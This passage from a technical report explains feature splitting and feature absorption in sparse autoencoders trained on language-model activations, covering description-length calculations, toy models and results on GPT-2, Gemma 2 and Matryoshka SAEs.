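Some of the extra latents in a wider dictionary can represent properties that a smaller dictionary missed. Others can divide up a property it already represented, so that several narrow latents replace a broad one. Researchers at Anthropic reported this second effect in 2023 and called it *feature splitting*. In one example, a small SAE had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger SAE had three, with one firing on letters, one on digits, and one on base64 that encodes ordinary text.

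### Useful and wasteful splits

Ayonrinde and colleagues take one example of a good split and one of a bad split from the Anthropic work. In the good split, a latent for mathematical terminology gives way in larger dictionaries to separate latents for quantifiers, category theory and prepositions in mathematical text. Each is a natural concept that the smaller dictionary did not represent well. In the bad split, a larger dictionary had dozens of latents for the letter P, each firing in a different context. Ayonrinde and colleagues think such latents only recombine directions the dictionary already has, which lowers L0 without explaining anything new.

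The Anthropic team instead thought the single P latent in the small dictionary looked like a bug, because a network benefits little from using capacity on a latent that only identifies the token it has just read. The narrower P latents had different effects on the network's predictions, so they were not simply copies of each other.

This disagreement rests on two explanations of splitting. The Anthropic team conjectured that the network has many narrow features that point in similar directions, which a small dictionary merges. Splitting would then bring the dictionary closer to the network's own features. The other explanation is that the network has fewer, more basic features, and training for sparsity creates extra latents for common combinations of them. In that case, splitting would take the dictionary further from the network's features. Both explanations could be true of different latents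 in the same SAE.

Some splits are hard to justify under either explanation. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied GPT-2 small on a task where the model must identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. The relevant features were already known, so the paper could compare the SAEs' latents with them. Some yes-or-no features had split into many smaller latents with no clear interpretation.

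### Measuring splits with a probe

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting using an easily checked property, the first letter of a token. They used Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its open Gemma 2 models. For each letter, they trained a classifier on the SAE's latents, kept the k latents with the largest weights, and trained a second classifier, called a *k-sparse probe*, on those alone.

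They then raised k from 1 to 15 and recorded the F1 score at each value. F1 is high only if the probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. If adding one latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as a split. They chose this threshold by judgement, after looking at examples where splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

In an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, the feature for tokens that start with L is split between two latents, one for lowercase l and one for capital L. A probe that uses both does much better than a probe that uses one. For the letter N, adding a second latent makes hardly any difference. Across SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, the average number of splits per letter was higher at lower L0, as expected if splitting is a way to make codes sparser.

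Chanin and colleagues don't consider such splits necessarily harmful, because both L latents are easy to recognise and two are more useful than one for some purposes. They worry more about general latents that fail to fire on some inputs where they should. Their test needs a property that someone has already labelled, so it can count the latents for a known letter but can't find splits that nobody suspects.

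### The two-feature toy model

Ayonrinde and colleagues use a toy model to work out when splitting a feature shortens the description. The model has two binary features, A and B, with directions v_A and v_B. For example, A might be "starts with L" and B "starts with a capital". Each activation is then zero, v_A, v_B or v_A + v_B.

The first dictionary has a latent for A and a latent for B, and both fire when both features are present. If A and B have probabilities p_A and p_B, then

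L0 = p_A + p_B

description length = H(p_A) + H(p_B)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), the entropy of something that is on with probability p.

The second dictionary has three latents, of which at most one fires at a time: one for A without B, one for B without A, and one for both together, with the direction v_A + v_B. In the example these would be lowercase L, capitals other than L, and capital L. An ordinary encoder can learn this, because for each of the three nonzero activations one can draw a line that separates it from the rest. If both features are present with probability p_AB, then

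L0 = p_A + p_B − p_AB

description length = H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB)

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. The second has a lower L0 if A and B ever occur together, so a score based on L0 and distortion always favours the split. Description length favours it only when A and B occur together often enough.

The values in the table are calculated from these formulas, not reported by Ayonrinde and colleagues. Each feature is present 10 percent of the time. The last column is the entropy of the four possible activations, which is the shortest possible average code length.

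| Correlation of A and B | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents | Bits, best joint code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 0.16 | 0.200 | 0.176 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.924 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.145 | 0.938 | 0.837 | 0.826 |

When the features are independent, splitting lowers L0 but lengthens the description. The two dictionaries have equal description lengths at a correlation near 0.16, and at 0.5 the split dictionary's description is about a tenth of a bit shorter.

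A correlation of 0.16 is weak, with B present in 24 percent of the cases with A and 8 percent of the cases without. The break-even correlation is lower for rarer features. If each feature is present 1 percent of the time, it is about 0.02, which means the features occur together 2.7 times as often as chance predicts. The average latent in Bloom's GPT-2 SAE is even rarer, firing on only 0.26 percent of tokens. Many pairs of related features in a language model probably exceed the break-even correlation, so description length would still allow a lot of splitting.

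Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that a latent for the combination of A and B must meet a stricter condition when the dictionary's width is fixed. That latent takes the place of one that could represent a new direction and reduce distortion, while the combination would only shorten the code. The combination therefore has to save enough bits to make up for the lost accuracy. This condition doesn't help when a researcher is free to widen the dictionary.

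### Why the result depends on the code

The last column of the table has one figure per row because the figure is the same for both dictionaries. Both distinguish the same four cases: neither feature, A alone, B alone, and both. A joint code can give each case its own codeword, whose length depends only on how common the case is, not on how many latents fire. Joint coding therefore gives the same length for any two dictionaries whose codes match one to one, since each is a relabelled version of the other.

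The difference between the two dictionaries therefore comes entirely from sending the latents separately. Separate coding wastes bits whenever one latent carries information about another. With two latents, it wastes nothing if A and B are independent and 0.112 bits at a correlation of 0.5. With three latents, it always wastes a little, because when one latent fires, the other two can't. The waste is 0.016 bits when the features are independent and 0.011 bits at a correlation of 0.5. So the toy model tests which set of latents is closer to statistically independent.

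Counting the bits needed to send the dictionary hardly helps to separate the two. The third direction is the sum of the other two, so the sender only has to specify which directions to add. In a dictionary of 25,000 latents, this takes about 30 bits, sent once.

A better argument for the separate code than independent additivity is that people study latents one at a time. Both dictionaries have linear decoders and satisfy independent additivity equally well, so it cannot justify the separate code here. But someone who studies latents one at a time gets no benefit from knowing that two of them usually fire together, and has to learn about each from scratch. The separate code measures the description length for such a reader, which makes statistical independence a reasonable goal. Latents can still be close to independent and hard to understand. At a correlation of 0.5, for example, the shorter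 description has a latent for "A without B", and nobody can explain when that latent fires without mentioning B.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how sparsity rewards latents for combinations ("blue square") over latents for the basic parts ("blue" and "square"). In its hypothetical example, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two at a time. A large one could have nine, one for each coloured shape, and use only one at a time.

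Description length, as Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate it, also gives the nine latents a better score than the six, as L0 does. Suppose that every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes, that all nine combinations are equally common, and that strengths don't vary. The six latents, one for each colour and each shape, each fire a third of the time, and their entropies add up to 5.51 bits. The nine latents, one for each combination, each fire a ninth of the time, and their entropies add up to 4.53 bits. The nine score better even though colour and shape are independent, because each latent is coded separately. An input can have only one colour and one shape, so coding the latents separately wastes bits, and it wastes more with six latents than with nine.

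The advantage persists in larger versions. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, 200 basic latents take 16.2 bits per input and 10,000 combined latents take 14.7. If every direction took 5,376 bits, as in the GPT-2 example, the savings would offset the bits needed for the 9,800 extra directions after about 37 million inputs, and SAE training sets are usually much larger than that.

A code that treated colour as one choice out of three and shape as another would send the six-latent version in 3.17 bits, which is also the shortest possible length for the nine-latent version. Such a code requires knowing which latents belong to the same property, and the entropy formula doesn't use that information. The claim that description length discourages wasteful splitting therefore holds for independent on-off features but fails in the common case of a property with several exclusive values.

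### Two explanations of the same activation

Splitting compares different dictionaries, but a single dictionary can also offer more than one way to write an activation. Ayonrinde has called this the "choosing problem". Suppose that a dictionary contains the directions f₁ and f₂, and also f₃ = f₂ − αf₁. Then

f₁ + f₂ = (1 + α)f₁ + f₃

Both sides use two latents and give the same vector, so their L0 and distortion are equal. But if f₂ and f₃ have different labels, a person reading the latents gets two different explanations of one activation.

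Description length can break the tie, because rare values take more bits than common ones. If α is 3, the right-hand side needs f₁ at a strength of 4, so if f₁ usually fires at a strength of about 1, the left-hand side has the shorter description. L0 cannot distinguish the two sides. Training with an L1 penalty would also favour the left-hand side, which has the smaller sum of strengths, but Ayonrinde objects that nobody has given a principled reason for breaking ties by the L1 norm.

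Ayonrinde found a real example in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 16 of Gemma 2. According to the automatically written labels, one way of writing the activation is entirely about symbols, while the other includes expressions of inability. But α is only 0.01, and subtracting a hundredth of f₁ from f₂ barely changes it, so f₂ and f₃ are nearly parallel. The strengths of f₁ in the two versions are 1 and 1.01, which would usually round to the same value or to neighbouring ones.

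The example is therefore mainly about two latents with almost the same direction and different labels, rather than rival combinations. This can happen because a latent's label describes the text on which it fires, which depends on the encoder, while its direction belongs to the decoder. An encoder can separate two contexts even if the decoder adds nearly the same vector in both. Here description length breaks the tie in favor of the latent that fires more often, whether or not its label is the better explanation.

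Description length is more useful when measured across a whole dataset. Merging the two latents then lowers it slightly, as with duplicated latents, but leaves L0 unchanged if they rarely fire together.

### How far splitting can go

The training loss does little to discourage splitting. Under an L1 penalty, two latents with perpendicular directions of length 1, each firing at a strength of 1, add 2 to the penalty. A single latent of length 1 pointing along their sum gives the same vector at a strength of √2, so it adds only about 1.41. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) extends this argument to show that, if the dictionary is wide enough, one of the best possible solutions has a separate latent for every data point, which is the memorising dictionary discussed earlier.

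Splitting doesn't always go that far. When the same paper trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a flat cross, the best solution used only four, one for each arm. All the points on an arm lie in the same direction from the centre, so a single latent can reach them all at different strengths. For data like this, splitting stops when every direction has its latent. A language model's activations combine dozens of features at different strengths and probably point in a vast number of directions, so the result gives little reason to expect splitting to stop at a practical width. Features that vary along a curve can also use up latents without adding new concepts.

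*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports a more extreme example. Training minimises the sum of reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. For one data distribution, a random dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower sum than the best possible dictionary with two.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) tries to avoid splitting by decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations. Its method, VPD, breaks the weights into subcomponents and aims to use as few as possible on each input. As VPD's capacity increased, the number of subcomponents active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The paper compared VPD with transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input. Transcoders with about 32,000 latents had more latents in use than those with about 4,000.

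The paper concludes that splitting is not a significant problem for VPD. The result is encouraging, but a steady count can have other causes. The ReLU SAEs that Choi and colleagues trained on GPT-2 also stopped gaining usable latents as they grew wider, because the extra latents died. The count also doesn't show whether the roughly 6,500 subcomponents match the network's basic parts or are combinations of them.

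### Whether any width gives the right units

Researchers once hoped that a sufficiently wide SAE would find a *canonical* set of units. Leask and colleagues call a set canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity on eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and on two Gemma Scope SAEs.

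Their first method, *SAE stitching*, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Adding a latent improves the reconstruction if it captures something the smaller SAE lacked, but worsens it if the smaller SAE already represents the same thing, because the reconstruction then includes that thing twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the latents by comparing their directions. In GPT-2, they counted a latent as new if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

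By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were new compared with the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE has no similar latent. Adding all the new latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10 percent, so it had missed information, not just described it more coarsely.

The remaining latents resembled ones in the smaller SAE, and substituting them for their counterparts almost always lowered L0. Some were narrower versions of a single latent in the smaller SAE, as in ordinary splitting. Others resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, which suggests that they represent combinations like "blue square".

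To check for combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 latents and expressed each of the 49,152 decoder directions of a large GPT-2 SAE as a sum of about four parts. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E.

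They also tested whether a latent could be identified from descriptions of its parts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read those descriptions and had to pick the latent's own description out of five. It was right for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20 percent. The four wrong options came from random latents, so a rough idea of the topic was often enough to pick the right one.

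The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. The rest could reflect something specific to Einstein or a failure of the meta-SAE. We can fairly conclude that many latents in large SAEs are partly combinations, but it is less clear that they are only combinations.

Scoring by description length would often favor keeping the Einstein latent anyway. With 7 bits for each strength, naming one latent out of 49,152 takes about 23 bits. Naming an unordered set of four out of 2,304, with four strengths, takes about 68 bits and reconstructs the direction less well. The comparison is rough, because some of the four might already be active for other reasons, and the Einstein latent also adds a little to the code on every token where it is inactive. But it suggests that a short description and atomic latents are different goals. A person reading the code might also prefer one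 latent for a familiar concept like Einstein to four latents for its parts.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete set of atomic units, and that researchers should try several widths and choose whichever suits the task. They acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. The latents depend on the chosen width, but they are not arbitrary, since 94 percent of the latents in one SAE had a near match in another of the same width.

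In the forum discussion of their paper, Ayonrinde and colleagues leaned towards looking for a single good SAE, perhaps one with a built-in hierarchy for coarse and fine detail. They suspected that people want several widths partly because they have come to accept bad splits as unavoidable. Description length could be used to choose a single width, but in Leask's experiments narrow dictionaries miss some features and wide ones combine features. An intermediate width may well do some of both.

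### Whether narrow latents are easier to explain

If splitting made latents easier to understand, that might justify having more of them. The usual measure of how easy they are to understand is the *automated interpretability score*. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the version in SAEBench, in which a language model reads examples of text that activate a latent and writes a description of the latent. The model then uses the description to predict which of a set of new passages will activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions.

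*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found similar interpretability scores for dictionaries of different sizes on Pythia 70M, including dictionaries with fewer latents than the activation vector has entries. The paper still described larger dictionaries as better, because they explained more of the activations with latents that were about as easy to interpret.

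*CE-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark with its own predicted interpretability score, compared 15 SAEs of one design on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. Wider SAEs consistently scored higher, which the paper takes as support for the idea that an SAE needs enough latents to keep unrelated meanings apart. That may be right, but wider dictionaries contain both more new latents and more split ones, and an average over the whole dictionary doesn't show which kind raised the score.

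Scores for single latents also don't measure how many latents someone has to read to understand a concept. A dictionary with separate latents for blue squares, blue circles and so on could get perfect scores, since each description would be short and accurate. But a person who wanted to know how the network represents blue would have to find all of these latents and notice what they share.

Tests that start from a concept partly avoid this problem. Leask and colleagues tried to predict known properties, such as the sentiment of a review, from the single best latent in each of their GPT-2 SAEs. The effect of width on accuracy varied by dataset, and larger dictionaries gave no consistent gain. They also removed up to 50 latents linked to one concept and measured how much this damaged that concept without affecting others. Scores on this test tended to fall as the SAEs got wider, though not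 steadily. Splitting would have this effect if it spread a concept over more latents than the test removed.

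## Absorption: general latents that fall silent when a specific one fires

When a feature splits cleanly, people can still recognise the pieces, such as separate latents for lowercase l and capital L. It is harder to notice when a latent seems to represent a general feature but does not fire on some inputs that have it. Chanin and colleagues named this *feature absorption*. For example, a latent for "starts with S" may fire on most words that start with S but not on "short", because a separate latent for "short" already supplies the "starts with S" direction.

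Absorption lowers L0 and can leave the reconstruction unchanged, so a score based on L0 and distortion favours it. Description length favours it too if the code sends every latent separately. A code that sends specific latents only when a general one fires can instead favour latents without absorption, provided that the strengths of the latents add few bits.

### How a specific latent takes over a general direction

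The word "short" starts with S, so the feature for "short" never appears without the feature for "starts with S". Two features related this way form a hierarchy, with the general one as the *parent* and the specific one as the *child*. On the word "short", the activation contains the sum of both features' directions.

An SAE with a faithful latent for each feature needs two active latents for the word "short". An SAE can use just one if its "short" latent points along the sum of the two feature directions and its "starts with S" latent stays off. The reconstruction is the same and L0 is lower. The "starts with S" latent still has the right decoder direction, but its encoder now detects "starts with S, but isn't short".

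Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. They used four features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, each with a strength of 1 when present. The first was present in 25 percent of inputs and the other three in 5 percent each. They trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million of the resulting activations. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

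They then made the second feature (the child) occur only with the first (the parent), still in 5 percent of inputs. The SAE's latent for the parent kept its direction but stopped firing whenever the child was present. The latent for the child now pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The other two latents still matched their features. This SAE had exactly as many latents as features, so absorption does not require an oversized dictionary.

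Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting. Let v_A be the parent's direction and v_B the child's, both of length 1. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | v_A − δv_B | v_A |
| Child latent | v_B | v_B + δv_A |

If only the parent feature is present, the parent latent fires at a strength of 1 and the child latent stays silent. If both are present, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1, and the decoder adds them up to

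(1 − δ)v_A + (v_B + δv_A) = v_A + v_B

The reconstruction is therefore perfect at every δ. The average L1 norm is p_A + (1 − δ)p_B, where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two features. At the frequencies in the experiment, it falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.25 as δ rises. So gradient descent can move from a faithful dictionary to an absorbed one in small steps that each lower the loss.

In the proof, the child latent's decoder direction gets longer as δ rises, but SAEs with an L1 penalty normally keep decoder directions at a fixed length. If that length is 1, the child latent has to fire more strongly to compensate. The L1 norm still falls until δ reaches 1, but only to about 0.27.

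TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but absorption can still improve their reconstruction. When one latent fires in place of two, the SAE can use the freed slot for another feature. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on 12 artificial features, again with one nested in another, and found clear absorption there too.

*Partial absorption* occurs when the parent feature's strength varies or the child feature sometimes appears without the parent. An absorbed child latent adds both directions in a fixed proportion, so it cannot reproduce variation in the parent's strength. In a variant of the first experiment, the parent latent fired weakly to correct for this. It fired at 0.22 when both features had a strength of 1, and did not fire when the parent feature's strength dropped to 0.75. In another variant, the child appeared without the parent 5 percent of the time. The parent latent fired at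 0.67 when both features were present and at 1 when the parent was alone.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* gives a more general theory, in which a faithful pair of parent and child latents is unstable for almost any arrangement of their directions. Absorption makes the two latents mutually exclusive, which is stable. The paper treats absorption as a kind of feature splitting in which the general latent becomes a category for "none of the more specific ones".

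### The word "short" in Gemma 2

To look for absorption in a real language model, Chanin and colleagues showed Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then asked it for the first letter of a new word. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the new word. A linear probe is a simple classifier, which here finds the direction separating words with a given first letter from all others.

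In a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S" and identifies such words with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on the token "short", although the probe classifies the token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of the word such as "SHORT", is active instead.

On "short", latent 1085 adds a similar amount of the probe's direction for S as latent 6510 does on other words. Its cosine similarity with that direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly.

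Chanin and colleagues tested whether this was a coincidence with no effect on the model's answer. They used ablation, which means setting a latent to zero and measuring how the output changes. Their measure was the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that only the missing latent could change the result. Removing latent 1085 reduced the measure by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5.

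They then removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, which no longer had a significant effect. So the model relied on the part of latent 1085 that points towards "starts with S", and not on whatever else the latent represents about the word. This is strong evidence, but only for one word in one SAE.

Absorption may also make it harder to control a model through its latents. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on the latent for another. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this replaced a substantial share of the answers. But that share is an average across words, and the edit worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, but so could other faults in the latents.

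### Counting absorbed words

To find out how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues turned the case of "short" into a general test, which they applied to each letter:

1. Find the main latents for the letter with a k-sparse probe, as in the test for splitting, and include all the parts if the feature has split.
2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
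3. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on these words.
4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.

The *absorption rate* is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the linear probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but they report that similar values give similar results. The required lead of 1, for instance, could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.

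They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. It varied greatly between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers. They conclude that adjusting an SAE's width or sparsity may reduce absorption but will not remove it.

The test works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Around layer 18, the model copies the letter information from the word to the position where it writes its answer. After that, changing the activation at the word has little effect, whether or not a latent has absorbed the letter. Chanin and colleagues expect absorption in the later layers as well, but they cannot confirm it with this test.

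The test probably also undercounts absorption in the layers where it works. It misses words on which two or more latents share the absorbed direction, because no single latent then has a large enough lead. It also misses partial absorption, because it requires the main latents to be completely silent. Chanin and colleagues accepted the undercount because they wanted to establish that absorption exists, and a strict test does that more convincingly.

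Karvonen and colleagues loosened the test for SAEBench after manual inspection revealed absorption that the original had missed. Their version covers every layer and includes partial absorption and absorption by several latents. According to *Feature Hedging* (2025), the test checks for latents that point along the probe's direction and fire in place of the main ones.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets out the current scoring rule and extends it from first letters to families of concepts. Under this rule, *full absorption* occurs when the main latents are silent and one other latent supplies at least 40 percent of the activation's component along the probe's direction. A separate score, *mean fractional absorption*, measures how much of this component other latents contribute when the main ones supply too little. It includes up to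 three other latents, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1.

The newer version finds more cases, but it no longer checks by ablation that the model uses the absorbed direction. Its scores also can't be compared with the original absorption rates.

### Why the strongest examples hide the fault

Researchers usually decide what a latent represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. This gives them evidence about the latent's *precision*, the share of its firings that fit the description, but not about its *recall*, the share of fitting inputs on which it fires. The examples for latent 6510 could all be words that start with S, and researchers still couldn't tell from them that the latent doesn't fire on "short".

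Chanin and colleagues measured the precision and recall of the first-letter latents in Gemma Scope. At low L0 the latents had high precision and low recall, and at high L0 the reverse was true. A very sparse SAE therefore looks best in the examples that people read, but its latents miss more of the cases they appear to cover. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and 50 to 100 in later layers, though the best L0 differed between letters. No SAE matched the linear probe. Chanin and colleagues offer absorption as only a partial explanation for the low recall.

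The automated interpretability score is not much better at detecting absorption. SAEBench tests a latent's written description on passages that activate the latent and on random passages, most of which do not. A word that the latent misses lowers the score only if it appears in one of the random passages, which will be rare for a word like "short".

A few missed words may not matter when the goal is a rough idea of what a latent represents. They matter much more when the latent is used to detect something like biased or deceptive behaviour, because its label doesn't help predict which cases it will miss.

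### The toy example in bits

Description length leaves out the encoder, so it doesn't count the extra complexity that absorption adds to the encoder's rules. For example, "starts with S, but isn't the word 'short'" is a more complicated rule than "starts with S", but the description length doesn't include either rule.

The table gives the description length for the parent and child features in Chanin and colleagues' first experiment, with p_A = 0.25 and p_B = 0.05. The calculation is new to this report. The table omits the two independent features because they take the same number of bits in every row.

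| Latents and code | L0 | Bits for which latents fire | Total with 7 bits per strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, separate code | 0.30 | 1.098 | 3.20 |
| Absorbed, separate code | 0.25 | 1.008 | 2.76 |
| Faithful, child sent only when the parent fires | 0.30 | 0.992 | 3.09 |
| The same, with one strength for both latents | 0.30 | 0.992 | 2.74 |

With a separate code, the faithful latents take H(0.25) + H(0.05) bits and the absorbed ones take H(0.20) + H(0.05). The child latent fires equally often in both dictionaries, so the totals differ only because the parent latent fires less often under absorption. This always shortens the code if the parent feature is present in no more than half of the inputs, as is presumably true of nearly all features in a language model. The separate code discourages the SAE from splitting two features that occur independently, but it rewards absorption however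 rare the child is.

Partial absorption takes more bits than either the faithful or the fully absorbed dictionary, as long as the rounding is fine enough to separate weak from strong firing. If the parent latent fires at full strength on 20 percent of inputs and weakly on another 5 percent, the receiver has to know which of three values it takes. Its entropy rises to 0.992 bits, and the total for both latents rises to 1.278. The L1 norm, by contrast, falls at every step towards full absorption. Because the entropy rises before it falls, an SAE trained to minimise it might stay faithful if it started out that way, even though full absorption would score better, but nobody appears to have tried this.

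In the third row, the sender uses the hierarchy, first stating whether the parent latent fires and mentioning the child only if the parent does. The parent still takes H(0.25) bits. The child is present in a fifth of the inputs that have the parent, so it takes H(0.20) bits, but only for the quarter of inputs where the parent fires. The faithful dictionary's description is now slightly shorter than the absorbed dictionary's description with a separate code.

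### "Animal" and "Bird"

Ayonrinde and colleagues make the same argument with two concepts. All birds are animals, so a feature for "animal" is active whenever a feature for "bird" is. They expect a conventional SAE to learn one latent for birds and another for "generic animals" that are not birds, which is absorption under another name. The alternative is to send "animal" first and "bird" only if "animal" is active. They compare these two lengths:

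conventional latents = H(p_A − p_B) + H(p_B)

hierarchical latents = H(p_A) + p_A × H(p_B / p_A)

The second is always shorter, although its L0 is higher because a bird now activates two latents. The paper gives this L0 as the probability of an animal plus the probability that an animal is a bird. It should be the probability of an animal plus the overall probability of a bird, or 0.30 in the toy example. With either formula, minimising L0 never favours the hierarchy, but minimising the number of bits can.

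But Ayonrinde and colleagues use the dependence between latents to shorten only the hierarchical code. Their conventional latents also depend on each other, since an animal that activates the "bird" latent never activates the "generic animal" latent. The sender could state whether "bird" is active, and state whether "generic animal" is active only when "bird" is not. As with splitting, this joint code makes the two dictionaries' description lengths equal. In the toy example, both are 0.992 bits.

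The advantage therefore comes from pairing a faithful dictionary with a better code, not from the dictionary itself. There may still be a good reason to allow the hierarchical code and not the other, though the number of bits does not reflect it. People already know that every bird is an animal, which helps them read the "bird" latent, but they would have to learn hundreds of exceptions to read a general latent with hundreds of absorbed words.

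### What the strengths add

Ayonrinde and colleagues treat both features as on or off. SAE latents also have strengths, and the faithful dictionary requires sending more of them. At 7 bits each, the strengths add 2.10 bits per input for the faithful dictionary and 1.75 for the absorbed one. The total is then 3.09 bits for the faithful dictionary with the hierarchical code and 2.76 for the absorbed one, so absorption again gives the shorter description.

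The hierarchical code saves only about 0.017 bits per input over the absorbed dictionary. The child fires in 5 percent of inputs, so the saving disappears if encoding the child's own strength takes more than about a third of a bit per firing. Even a one-bit strength would make the hierarchical code longer than the absorbed one.

In this experiment the strengths are always 1, so the receiver already knows them and they take no bits. Similarly, if the child's strength follows from the parent's, the sender can transmit one number for both, and the faithful dictionary does slightly better, at 2.74 bits.

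If the strengths vary independently, the comparison at 2.76 and 3.09 bits is unfair in the other direction, because the absorbed dictionary saves bits by discarding information. Its child latent has only one strength, so it cannot reproduce two independent ones, and the reconstruction gets worse. To correct the error, the parent latent has to fire weakly alongside the child, as it did in the experiment with varying strengths, which means sending two numbers.

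So the result depends on the error tolerance. With a loose tolerance, the SAE can ignore how strongly the parent feature is present, which makes absorption the shorter description, but a tight tolerance requires it to encode the strengths of both the parent and the specific feature. The strength might carry little information for a yes-or-no property, such as whether a word starts with a given letter, but nobody seems to have measured how many bits it needs in a real SAE.

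### A general latent that replaces the specific ones

Some newer work uses "absorption" to mean the reverse of what happened to "starts with S". *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to a dictionary in which a single latent for fruit replaces separate latents for apple, banana and pear, so the general latent survives and the specific ones disappear.

They calculate when this is worthwhile. Suppose that k of the specific features are present at once, and that each consists of the shared direction plus a part of its own with length α. Let λ be the penalty for each active latent. Specific latents reconstruct the input perfectly with a penalty of λk. The shared latent has a penalty of only λ but leaves an error of α²k. The shared latent is therefore better when

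λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For example, with two specific features present and α = 0.5, the penalty must exceed 0.5. A direct comparison of the two strategies on artificial data matched the formula to within 15 percent in all 30 settings, which is expected because the formula comes from the same two sums. Trained TopK SAEs are a better test, and their results closely matched the prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

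Zhang and colleagues then looked for the effect in SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model, using noun families from the WordNet lexical database. They had planned to score individual prompts, but that score depended mostly on family size. They developed another measure on one set of families and fixed it before testing it on a second set. On the second set, the measure followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. This supports a link between a family's structure and the SAE's dictionary, though the change of measure makes the result less conclusive than one from the original plan would have been.

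Losing the specific latents increases the reconstruction error, so a score that includes distortion can detect that they are missing. The silent "starts with S" latent is harder to detect because its silence need not add any error. Zhang and colleagues attribute that kind of absorption to training dynamics under an L1 penalty, but this explanation does not fit well with its appearance in TopK SAEs.

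### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-tested remedy changes the training loss. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) order the latents and divide them into nested dictionaries. In their largest SAEs, these contain the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and the full 65,536. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents, and the loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

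This penalizes absorption. Suppose that "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" comes later. If the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short", the smallest dictionary loses the S direction, so its error rises. The "short" latent can't make up for this because it isn't in the smallest dictionary. The protection depends on the order of the latents, so a parent and child in the same group could still merge.

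On artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, an ordinary SAE absorbed parents into children, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features with only small errors. Bussmann and colleagues also found absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its latent for female names still fired on the name.

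They then trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with other designs, using SAEBench. The figures below are for an average L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

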